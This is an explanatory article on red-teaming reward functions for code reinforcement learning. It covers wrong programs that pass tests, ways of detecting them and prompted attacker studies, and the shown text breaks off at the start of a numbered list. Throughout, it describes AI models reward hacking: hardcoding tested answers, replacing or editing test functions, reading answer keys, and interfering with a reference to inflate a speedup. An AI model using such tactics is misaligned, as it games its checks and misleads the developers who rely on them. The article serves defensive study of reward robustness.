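# Red-teaming a code reward by optimizing a policy against its tests

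## How tests serve as a reward, and how a wrong program can pass them

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of language models use it to teach programming because a computer can score each program by running it against a set of tests. But a wrong program can pass those tests, and training then makes the model more likely to write similar wrong programs. Red-teaming, a term from security, means attacking one's own system to find its faults early. For a code reward, that means searching, before a long and costly training run, for wrong programs that pass the tests.

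### The training loop

A coding task consists of a description in words and a *test suite*, the fixed set of automated checks whose result is the reward. The model under training is the *policy*. Given a task, it defines a probability distribution over programs, which can be sampled as many times as compute allows. In each training step, the policy writes several programs for each of a batch of tasks, an isolated machine runs every program on the tests, and the results become rewards. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi et al., 2025) uses the simplest rule, in which a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the better-scoring programs more probable. *HARDTESTS* uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each program against the other samples for the same task. The next step samples from the changed policy,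 and the process repeats for hundreds of steps or more.

Larger tasks follow the same loop. In the usual setup for real software projects, as *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes it, the policy gets a snapshot of a code repository and a bug report, then edits the code. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the real fix is in. Passing these tests only approximates the real objective, which is a correct fix.

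It can only ever be an approximation, because a test suite checks finitely many cases and a program has to handle far more. Take a task that asks for a function `is_leap(year)`. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose the test suite holds three years:

```python
def run_tests():
    assert is_leap(2024) == True
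    assert is_leap(2023) == False
    assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

A correct program passes the tests and earns a reward of 1. At least three kinds of wrong program also pass and earn 1, so the reward the algorithm receives does not favor the correct program over them.

### Three kinds of exploit

An *exploit* is a program or action that passes the test suite without solving the task, whether by accident or as a deliberate shortcut.

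The accidental kind is an honest bug:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This program gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. The only century year in the suite is 2000, which the program gets right because 2000 is divisible by 400 and so is a leap year. The program errs on only three years in every 400, so even a suite of 100 random years would miss the bug almost half the time. He et al. give a more serious example from competitive programming, where a program must also finish within a time limit. An algorithm on trees may run quickly on nearly every random tree but far too slowly on a tree that is one long chain, so the slow program passes unless somebody thinks to include a chain in the tests.

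*Special-casing* means that the program recognizes the tested inputs and answers those:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2024, 2000)
```

Real programs of this kind exist. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small models on programming problems whose prompts showed example tests, and deliberately rewarded passing those examples alone. One program they print, for a problem about coloring a grid, stores the answers for three grid sizes and returns zero for every other size. Special-casing also occurs where nobody planted a loophole. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined the released data behind an open coding agent, which consisted of attempts kept because they passed their tests. One patch used the state of the random number generator to work out which test was running, then returned answers from a stored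 table.

*Tampering* leaves the task alone and goes after the check itself:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return None

def run_tests():
    pass
```

If the training system loads submitted code into the same process as its own `run_tests()`, and the submission defines a function with that name, the later definition replaces the earlier one. A submitted version that loads last and checks nothing will report no failure. Deng and colleagues built a second testbed around almost exactly this gap. They tell the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, and the model can write that function itself. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the true tests or the model's own, so a correct solution and successful tampering both earn 3.5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a similar open environment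 in which the model can overwrite the evaluation tests. Gui's list of known methods in ordinary repositories includes modifying or deleting tests and exiting early with a success status.

The three kinds of wrong program need different repairs. Adding 1900 to the leap-year suite catches the honest bug but not the lookup table, which happens to return the right answer for that year. A test on 2028 would catch the table as written, though a policy that sees the new test could add an entry. Testing more years cannot catch the tampering program, because its replacement check ignores the year. Tampering is stopped by keeping the grader separate from the program's environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that grades each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that changes the patch makes to its own environment do not carry over into the grader. This separation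 does not address honest bugs or special-casing. The developer also has a second model examine passing submissions for signs of cheating, and gives zero reward to those the model judges to be hacks.

An honest bug is sometimes hard to tell from special-casing. Another program that Deng and colleagues print returns 0 when the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input unchanged. It is unclear from the code alone whether this is a misreading of the problem or a formula fitted to the visible examples, but the reward is the same either way. NIST, the US standards institute, took a similar position in 2025 on models that cheat in evaluations. It said that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

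A model may also find the real fix somewhere in the environment and copy it. This behavior falls outside all three kinds, and it exploits a leak in the environment more than a gap in the tests. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks in a sealed environment and found that nearly all of the models searched for the fix, first in the repository's history and then across the whole disk. If they had found it, their code would have been correct, so a search for wrong programs that pass the tests would not have flagged it.

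### How often passing programs are wrong

The most-quoted figures on faulty programs that pass competitive programming tests are old. The introduction to *HARDTESTS* states that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of coding problems, are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass in CodeContests, a similar collection, are correct but too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two numbers, but its 46% for CodeContests is the share of passing programs that are either wrong or too slow, and only 4% are wrong.

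Li and colleagues got these numbers through an early case of heavy search against fixed tests. They drew 10,000 programs per problem for APPS and 1,000,000 for CodeContests from a model with a billion parameters. They then picked 50 problems in each collection that the model had apparently solved and read one passing program for each by hand. With a sample this small, the 60% is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way, but better tests clearly helped. Before the team added tests to CodeContests and dropped problems with few tests, the collection averaged 12 tests per problem and 62% of the passing programs were wrong. Afterwards it averaged 204 tests per problem, and 4% were wrong. The changes were less effective at screening out slow programs. APPS averaged 21 tests per problem, so even a fairly large number of tests doesn't guarantee that passing programs are correct.

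He and colleagues measured a third collection, TACO, themselves. Their first version put the share of wrong programs among those that pass at more than 90% for difficult problems. The revised paper, *HARDTESTGEN*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference with a smaller dataset of 26,600 problems, breaks the result down by author and difficulty. The models wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 contest problems, and official tests or the contest sites' own verdicts settled which were right. The human programs come from a separate sample of 800 problems. Subtracting the paper's precision figures from 100% gives the share of passing programs that are wrong:

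| Author of the programs | Tests | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 4% | 24% | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | under 1% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 1% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Human programmers | TACO | 4% | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Human programmers | HardTests | 7% | 15% | 26% | 36% |

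If TACO's tests were the reward, more than four in five of the small model's rewarded programs on the hardest problems would be wrong. The new tests roughly halve the share of rewarded programs that are wrong for both models shown at that level, and barely change it for the human programs.

Papers in this field often call the share in the table a false positive rate. The *false-positive rate* in the usual statistical sense is a different ratio: of all the wrong programs of a given kind, the share that the tests accept. The two can lie far apart. Let *s* be the share of samples that are correct, *f* the false-positive rate, and suppose that every correct program passes. The share of passing programs that are wrong is then

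*f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *s*).

With *f* at 5%, a policy that is right half the time gets about 5% of its rewards for wrong programs, while one that is right 2% of the time gets about 71% of them that way from the same tests. This partly explains why the results in the table get worse with harder problems and weaker models. He et al. also suggest that weaker programmers write more programs that are correct but slow. In their data, 30% of the models' incorrect programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the human ones. Both effects probably contribute. A test suite's reliability can't be given as a single number, because it depends on who writes the programs.

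### Attacking the tests before training

These figures describe what passes when a model is trying to solve the problem. Red-teaming by optimization deliberately looks for wrong programs that pass. The tests stay fixed while an *attacker*, meaning a model together with its prompt and its access, searches for programs that pass them, either by drawing very many samples or by training on the test result as a reward. Whoever runs the attack then sorts the passing programs into right and wrong, typically by comparing them with a *reference solution* known to be correct, and inspects the wrong ones. If the attacker returns `year % 4 == 0`, the suite needs a test for a century year that is not a leap year, such as 1900. If it returns a new `run_tests()`, the grader needs to be moved to where the attacker's program can't change it.

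Such a search is a *red-team run*: a sampling or training run meant to find exploits, using a model that nobody plans to deploy. The *target run* is the real training run whose reward the developers want to check in advance. Doing the red-team run first matters for cost as well as safety. Before committing the computing power, according to Rajan, whoever assembles a training set needs to know what fraction of its tasks reward an incorrect solution.

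A person can check a test suite by reading it, but will find only the gaps they think of. Running a fixed list of known bad programs gives a repeatable score but covers only mistakes somebody has already written down. Optimizing a policy against the tests takes more resources than either method, but it can find exploits nobody listed, and it applies the same kind of pressure that the target run will apply later. It still misses any exploit the policy can't reach.

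If an attacker draws 10,000 programs for a task and none is an exploit, the tests may be strong or the attacker may be weak. Li and colleagues noted that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the share of wrong programs among those that pass. Rajan gave two attackers the same prompt and the same 49 repository tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22% of the tasks while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 58%. It is therefore unclear what is measured by the search budget, the number of samples or training steps spent before an exploit appears. No published study seems to have run the whole procedure on ordinary test suites with that budget as its main result, so the evidence has to come from prompted attackers, testbeds with planted loopholes and audits of training data.

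Even if the attacker finds an exploit, the target run may never learn it, or may learn a different one, because the policy, task order and training settings all differ. *Reward hacking indicators*, from EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, describes a case in which the run would probably be safe. The rate of hacking could be estimated reliably even when tiny, and it would be so low that the whole run's samples would be unlikely to contain a single hack. Deng and colleagues want to predict, before a run begins, when exploits will make up half of its samples. In their experiments, the policy that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that point first.

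## Telling wrong programs from right ones among those that pass

A red-team run returns programs that passed the tests, and many of them may be correct. Even an attacker told to cheat sometimes writes the real fix, because it can be the shortest program that passes. Separating exploits from correct solutions therefore requires evidence beyond those tests. Developers can run further tests, compare each program with the reference solution, build tasks whose tests no correct program can pass, or have a second model read the code. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from prompted models and benchmark submissions, and a policy trained against the tests may write exploits that are harder or easier to catch.

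### Held-out tests

The simplest method is to hide some of the tests from the attacker. A program that stores the answers to the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, at most ten, and gave three commercial coding agents the rest as files they could read and edit.

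Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classed seven as cheating and three as heuristics that worked on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. The paper treats these four as false alarms because its subject is cheating, but for somebody checking a reward they are correct detections, since accidental bugs are exploits too. For that purpose, a false alarm is a correct program that fails because a hidden test is wrong. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

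Held-out tests also miss exploits. In three cases an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a heuristic that passed every visible and hidden test. A typical heuristic in the study solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. If 0 is right for nearly all the large inputs in the suite, it will probably be right for the hidden ones too, because they come from the same suite. Gabor and colleagues recall an older case in which a program-repair system had to sort a list and returned an empty one, because the checker checked only whether the output was in order. Adding held-out tests with the same check would not have caught this.

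Repository tasks often come with ready-made held-out tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-screened bug reports from Python projects, runs only the test files that the real fix changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference solution passed. The projects' full test suites still miss many errors, since they passed half of the 22 patches that the team later judged wrong by hand.

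### Comparison with the reference, first as text

If a reference solution exists, the easiest check is to compare the passing program's text with it. Rajan strips whitespace and comments from the changed lines, treats `return None` and `return` as the same, and drops any passing patch that then matches the reference.

This check lowered the audit's main result, the share of tasks with an exploit, from 28.6% to 22.4%. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, had produced 25 passing patches on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five of the patches were copies of the reference, and on three of the tasks no other patch had passed, so those three were no longer counted as exploited.

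The attacker in that audit had seen the first 30 lines of each reference, labeled as the fix it must not write. Rajan then ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with this excerpt and three times without it. Copies of the reference made up 6 of 141 passing patches with the excerpt and 28 of 91 without it. The model had named one of the copies "minimal true fix". Rajan explains that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is the fix itself, though the model may also have memorized solutions to a well-known public benchmark. A policy in training would not normally see the reference either, so its passing programs will probably include many correct ones. Counting every pass as an exploit would then exaggerate the weakness of the tests.

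Matching the reference's text can show that a program is correct, but a program with different text may also be correct. One Django bug involved a `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes. The reference converts it with `bytes(value)`, while one of the attacker's patches uses `value.tobytes()`, which gives the same result.

### Differential probing

The next step is to run both programs on the same inputs and look for different answers. Rajan takes this method from PatchDiff, the tool Wang and colleagues built for their study. They reasoned that a wrong patch must behave differently from the reference in some situation, so they designed the tool to search for one. PatchDiff follows the project's own tests to find functions that lead to the changed code. It then prompts a language model to write tests for those functions that pass under one patch and fail under the other.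 It runs each test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

Rajan's version is simpler:

1. A model reads the bug report, the reference and the candidate patches, and writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It also marks which of these inputs the bug report describes.
2. The script runs twice on the reference. Any input that gives two different results drops out, since its answer depends on chance or on the clock.
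3. The script runs once on each candidate. A candidate that matches the reference on every remaining input counts as the same, and any other candidate counts as different.

On the leap-year task from the previous section, a script that calls `is_leap` on 1900 and 2028 would expose all three exploits. Replacing `run_tests()` does not protect the tampering program, because the script calls `is_leap` directly, without using the grader.

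Rajan probed the 20 passing patches that were not copies. Two behaved like the reference on every input, and the other 18 differed on at least one. Each of the 11 remaining tasks still had at least one patch that differed, so the rate stayed at 22.4%. Probing cost $4.18 in model fees, less than half the cost of the three further attack runs.

However, the pipeline can fail without reporting an error. One of Rajan's early scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the repository and then ran the tests, so the results were for a program that the attacker never wrote. The corrected script stops with an error if a patch does not apply in full.

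### Why a difference does not prove a patch wrong

Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of the passing patches in their study behaved differently from the reference. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, because it was unclear from the bug reports which behavior was right.

One undecided case concerns matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users saved certain figures to disk. The tool's patch leaves the figure's `canvas` attribute empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such errors. The reference keeps the attribute available. The bug report doesn't specify either behavior. The reference can also contain changes unrelated to the bug, and a probe can use inputs for which no behavior is defined. In 15 cases from Rajan's separate audit of training data, the passing patch followed the bug report more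 closely than the reference did.

A stricter count uses only inputs that the bug report describes. The choice of rule makes a large difference on Rajan's 49 tasks, even though the attacker and its patches stay the same:

| What a task needs in order to count | Tasks | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| A patch passes the tests | 14 | 28.6% |
| A passing patch is not a copy of the reference | 11 | 22.4% |
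| A passing patch differs from the reference on some probe input | 11 | 22.4% |
| A person reading a passing patch judged it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| A passing patch differs on an input the bug report describes | 4 | 8.2% |

The strictest rule leaves out some patches that should count. One works only for a property named `bar`, the name used in the test, and another works only for the test's database. Both special-case the test, but the rule excludes them because the probes caught them only on inputs the bug report does not mention. The looser rule counts too much. One of its 11 tasks is included because a patch handles an empty list correctly but not other kinds of empty collection, even though the bug report mentions only the list. The best estimate for this attacker is probably closer to the reader's 16%, though the sample is only 49 tasks from two projects.

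*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful rule, based on three nested sets of behavior. The smallest is the behavior the tests check, the next is everything the task description requires, and the largest is everything the reference does, including its own incidental choices. Exploits fall between the first set and the second, and harmless differences fall between the second and the third. A test that proves a program wrong, which the paper calls a witness, must therefore check something the task requires, and the reference must pass it while the program fails it.

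Writing tests from the description alone does not guarantee this, because a model may misjudge the expected answer and nothing would reveal the mistake. Tests written from the reference alone penalize valid alternatives. Yao and colleagues use the description to decide what to test and the reference to check the expected answer. A second model then compares each test with the description and rejects any that demand more than the description requires. If a requirement is only implied, they can record the fault as the description's rather than the program's.

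With this procedure they found witnesses against 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks. Running the code confirms that the program and the reference behave differently on each witness, but a model still has to judge whether the task required the tested behavior.

### Tasks and graders built to expose exploits

Another approach is to change the tests so that a correct program cannot pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this in two ways. A *one-off* change alters the expected answer in a single test, for example by replacing the 2023 line in the leap-year suite with `assert is_leap(2023) == True`. A *conflicting* change keeps the original line and adds the false one next to it, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. The model is instructed to follow the description and to stop if it finds a faulty test. A submission that still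 passes has violated the specification, for instance by special-casing the altered input or editing the test.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. To check them on SWE-bench tasks, the team ran each altered suite on the reference solution and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. At least one of the two passed in 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and the team removed those changes. After this and other filtering, 349 tasks remained in each version. The team did not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks because the benchmark lacks standard solutions.

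The design gives clean labels without any inspection of the code, but it measures how readily a model breaks a specification to pass, which is not what a red-team run measures. The altered suite is also not the one that will serve as the reward. The design also misses unintentional bugs. For example, `year % 4 == 0` wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, but it fails the altered leap-year tests just as the correct program does, so the tests don't reveal the error.

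It is also hard to infer intent from a pass. Gabor and colleagues object that many of the recorded cheats are corrections to wrong tests, which the instructions forbid but a developer might welcome. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to tolerate unexpected requirements.

A related method leaves the task solvable and plants a way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts the solution and the held-out tests in a folder, adds a note that the folder is off limits, and records every access. Each recorded access is real, but the monitoring misses cheating that doesn't involve the folder, so the measured rate of cheating is a lower bound.

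A more direct check on ordinary tasks is to look for known forms of tampering. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) looks for three tricks in the submitted code: forcing the exit code that signals success, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and adding a configuration file that alters the test runner. A submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of these tricks, passes the ordinary grader and fails a stricter one. The rule combines the search with the stricter grader because either can mislead when used alone. Code containing a trick may never run it or may be correct without it, and the stricter grader may reject a program for unrelated reasons. The combined rule avoids both errors but misses any trick outside the list.

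### Model judges

A model can check a program for signs of cheating even when no reference exists. The training run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses such models as judges, and some of them also check whether a hidden test requires something the task didn't specify. The developers also look for identical or nearly identical patches that received different grades, which doesn't require a reference either.

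Judges do well on short contest programs. In the study by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 gave one false positive on the problems with sound tests and missed no known case of cheating. But the data held only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not review all of the unflagged programs, so nobody knows how many cheats the judge missed.

Zhong and colleagues had better labels, because any program that passes an impossible task violates the specification. Their judges caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one missed cheat, the task was to replace outdated option names in Django. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match, calling this backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation, although the change contradicted the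 request.

The catch rate also depends on which model wrote the code. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written principles that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacks. It still learned to hack, and judges flagged a smaller share of its hacks than of those by gpt-oss-20b without the principles. A catch rate measured on one model may therefore overestimate the rate for another model, or for the same policy later in training.

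Model judges are a poor substitute for running code when running it would settle the question. Rajan had a model judge whether newly written tests would block known exploits, meaning that the reference solution passes the test and the exploit fails it. Running the code could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and only 31 were right. In 14 cases the reference failed the new test, and in 16 the exploit still passed. A judge is more useful for deciding whether the task required the behavior on which two programs differ, because execution can't settle that.

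### When the hidden check is weak

The errors so far mostly inflate the count. A weak hidden check lowers it, because any exploit that passes the check looks like a correct solution. The heuristics that passed all of the LiveCodeBench tests are an example. Probing can also miss exploits, because a dozen inputs may not reveal a difference. If the reference shares an exploit's bug, probing will find no difference.

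Strengthening tests in advance, without access to the submissions, caught few wrong programs when Yao and colleagues tried it. They ran SWE-ABS, a method that works this way, on three of their benchmarks, and its tests rejected only 9.9% of the submissions that their own audit had found wrong. The comparison favors the audit because it treats the audit's verdicts as the truth. But the audit plausibly did better because a test writer who can see the faulty program does not have to guess the mistake.

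Wang and colleagues found something similar with CoverUp, a tool that writes tests to exercise as much code as possible. It produced tests for 40 of 133 passing patches, but none of those tests distinguished a patch from its reference. PatchDiff, which takes both the patch and its reference as input, distinguished 56 of the 133 from their references.

Once a witness exists, it can be run against every other program for the same task. Yao and colleagues recovered 72.4% of the rejections from their individual audits this way, for about 15% of the price. But only 49% of the shared tests' rejections matched those of the individual audits, mainly because the task descriptions were vague. Shared tests are good for finding suspect programs, but each new failure still needs its own review.

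### What an exploit count must state

The share of passing programs found to be wrong can depend heavily on the standard of proof. Two audits examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose designers wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak inherited ones. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing submissions, while Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The audits covered different models and submissions, and Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. But 542 of Rajan's patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement that the probe writer traced to the instructions. Two model judges agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter model review reduced the number to 12. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from their different standards of proof.

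A report of an exploit count should include the count at each of these stages, from passing the tests to final confirmation, and name the person or model that made the final decision. It should also identify the attacker, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker saw the tests or the reference, since the share of reference copies depends heavily on that access. It should specify whether the count is of programs or tasks, because one task can yield many exploits.

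Undecided cases should be reported too. In a sample of 100 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan confirmed exploits on 23 tasks. On 35 more, he found passing patches that the probes could not show to be right or wrong. Leaving those 35 out of the exploit count is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the 23 might assume the other 77 tasks are sound. A count of zero means little without an estimate of how many exploits the hidden check can catch. Running the check on known exploits, as Zhong and colleagues did with their judges, gives at least a rough one.

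## Searching for exploits by sampling and prompting, without training

The red-team run that takes the least compute is to sample many programs from a model, without training it, and keep those that pass the tests. The developer can find honest bugs just by asking for a solution and drawing many samples, as Li and colleagues did. To find special-casing and tampering, the developer usually has to prompt the model to pass the tests without solving the task.

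Most models rarely cheat unless told to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks where shortcuts were available, using a prompt that mentioned neither cheating nor monitoring. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models with rates near zero cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks. Models told to cheat do so far more often, though they were tested on different tasks. Prompted attacks therefore show which exploits the tests allow, but their success rate is a poor estimate of how often a policy would cheat on its own.

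### How the attacker changes the result

Rajan's 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified allow the clearest comparison of attackers, because the tasks and the method of confirming exploits stay the same. The attacker receives the bug report, the tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, and the 30-line excerpt from the reference. It proposes up to three patches per task and rates its confidence in each. Only patches it rates at least 7 out of 10 are run against the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 127 patches this way, for $1.43 in model fees.

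The table also includes the six runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, three with the excerpt and three without it. As before, an exploit is a passing patch that differs from the reference on at least one probe input. The stricter rule counts only inputs that the bug report describes.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks with an exploit, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with excerpt (one run) | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
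| Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt (three runs) | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt (three runs) | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

The newer model more than doubles the rate under either rule. Removing the excerpt nearly halves the newer model's rate, from 57.8% to 32.0%, partly because the attacker then often writes the real fix. The attacker also passes the tests on fewer tasks without the excerpt, perhaps because the excerpt shows where in the repository to work. A policy in training would not see the reference, so 32.0% is probably the better estimate of how often this model could exploit the tests in a target run. The 57.8% rate is what a red team can find with the excerpt.

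Repeating the search also exposed more exploitable tasks. Each run with the excerpt found exploits on 28 or 29 tasks, but not all the same ones, and the three runs together found them on 35. A developer who repaired only the tasks from one run would have left at least six exploitable tasks unrepaired.

Rajan also checked whether ordinary coding systems pass the exploitable tasks unusually often. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate on the 28 exploitable tasks from the first Sonnet 5.5 run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for all 32 tasks the attacker had passed, honestly or not. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because these tasks are easy to pass. After pooling the three runs, Rajan found a small remaining effect of exploitability, which random selections of equally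 passable tasks matched only 1.4% of the time.

### Attacks with and without sight of the tests

Newer benchmarks can also be exploited. Rajan attacked four of them with Sonnet 5.5, usually making two attempts per task. In one, the model was given only what a normal solver sees, and in the other it was also given the tests. A passing attack counted only if it failed an additional test, or a repaired grader, that the reference solution passed.

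As mentioned earlier, these attacks exploited 23 of 100 tasks on SWE-bench Pro V2, even though its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. In one exploit, code that should have rewritten database queries was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a security option rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. DeepSWE had exploits on 9 of 112 tasks. In one of them, a program that should have encoded data for later use kept it in memory instead, so only the process that encoded the data could decode it.

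The attacker did worse on two benchmarks of command-line tasks, finding exploits for 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science. It found all three only after reading the tests. All of these counts are lower bounds because the attacker had so few attempts per task.

A case from KernelBench shows how much seeing the tests can help an attacker. This benchmark asks for a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and the reward is a reference program's running time divided by the kernel's. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that read the test code and realized that slowing the reference down would also raise the reward. It interfered with the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers that could see the tests used this idea twice, while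 none of the 49 attackers that couldn't see them did. Zhong and colleagues note that an attacker that couldn't see the tests could have had the same idea, since it follows from the reward formula.

An attacker that sees the tests can also find exploits that a policy would almost never find, such as overwriting one internal variable by name. The team prompts the attacker not to use an exploit if it would have had almost no chance of finding it without the source code. This keeps the search closer to what might happen in training, but it relies on the attacker to estimate that chance.

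### Changing correct answers instead of looking for cheats

Attackers look for shortcuts, so they can overlook a test that is too loose. *Grader mutation* is a way to look for loose tests without an attacker, by damaging the reference solution's output in known ways and running each damaged version through the grader. For the leap-year suite from the first section, one could flip the reference solution's answer for one year at a time. The suite would reject the flips for 2000, 2023 and 2024 and accept all the others, including 1900.

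Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A script that used no language model produced 780 damaged outputs through changes such as scaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows and truncating files. The graders for 35 tasks accepted no output that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. Four other graders accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond that precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minima were not numbers.

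None of the one-shot attacks had exploited the five tasks with loose graders. A stronger attacker worked as an agent for up to an hour per task. It was told to build a model of the grader and try at least three kinds of attack, but it was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. It passed none of the 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with loose graders.

Mutation, like a fixed list of bad programs, covers only the kinds of damage somebody has thought of. Its results can also need expert judgment. One grader accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large. Rajan did not repair the grader because a specialist would have to decide how much error to allow in the method behind the map.

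### Exploits across 1,860 command-line tasks

The largest prompted attack covers five benchmarks of command-line tasks, such as configuring a service, repairing a script or training a small model. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the task descriptions and told them to find shortcuts, without showing them the tests. They report exploits on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. A model judge confirmed the exploits, and the team found no false positives when it checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

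The exact share of exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 331 exploitable tasks in the released dataset. It counts 1,860 distinct tasks, because the benchmarks overlap and the larger total includes 108 tasks twice. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many of the same researchers, reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 (22%), with the same total of 3,632 successful attacks. The counts for a single benchmark can differ much more. For the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues report 13 exploitable tasks and Zeng and colleagues report 47.

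The search had two stages. More than 40,000 attempts across all the tasks produced 395 candidates, and further attempts on these produced the final dataset. The results for the tasks in that dataset show that attackers differ in more than skill:

| Attacker | Exploits | Honest solutions | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 |

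All three models had instructions to avoid the honest solution. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the reward in 87% of its attempts, the highest share of the three, but almost half of its passing attempts solved the task properly, compared with only about 2% of Gemini's. A capable model that tends to solve tasks honestly can therefore be a weak attacker, and a developer who uses only one model may wrongly conclude that the tests are strong.

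Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits into overlapping classes. The most common, with 2,243 of the 3,632 exploits, was the *hollow implementation*, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. Attackers fabricated the expected output in 1,071 cases and met the wording of a requirement but defeated its purpose in 849. They read test code or answer keys in 529 cases, and replaced or altered system programs and libraries in 428.

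Many tasks had several unrelated exploits. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it using either empty software packages with the right names, an idle process that looked like a display server, or a stand-in for the command that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the other two open.

### Attack, repair and attack again

This is why Zhong and colleagues alternate attacks with repairs, in what they call a hacker-fixer loop:

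1. An attacker gets up to three attempts to pass without solving the task. Later attempts come with summaries of the failed ones and the test output that explains why they failed.
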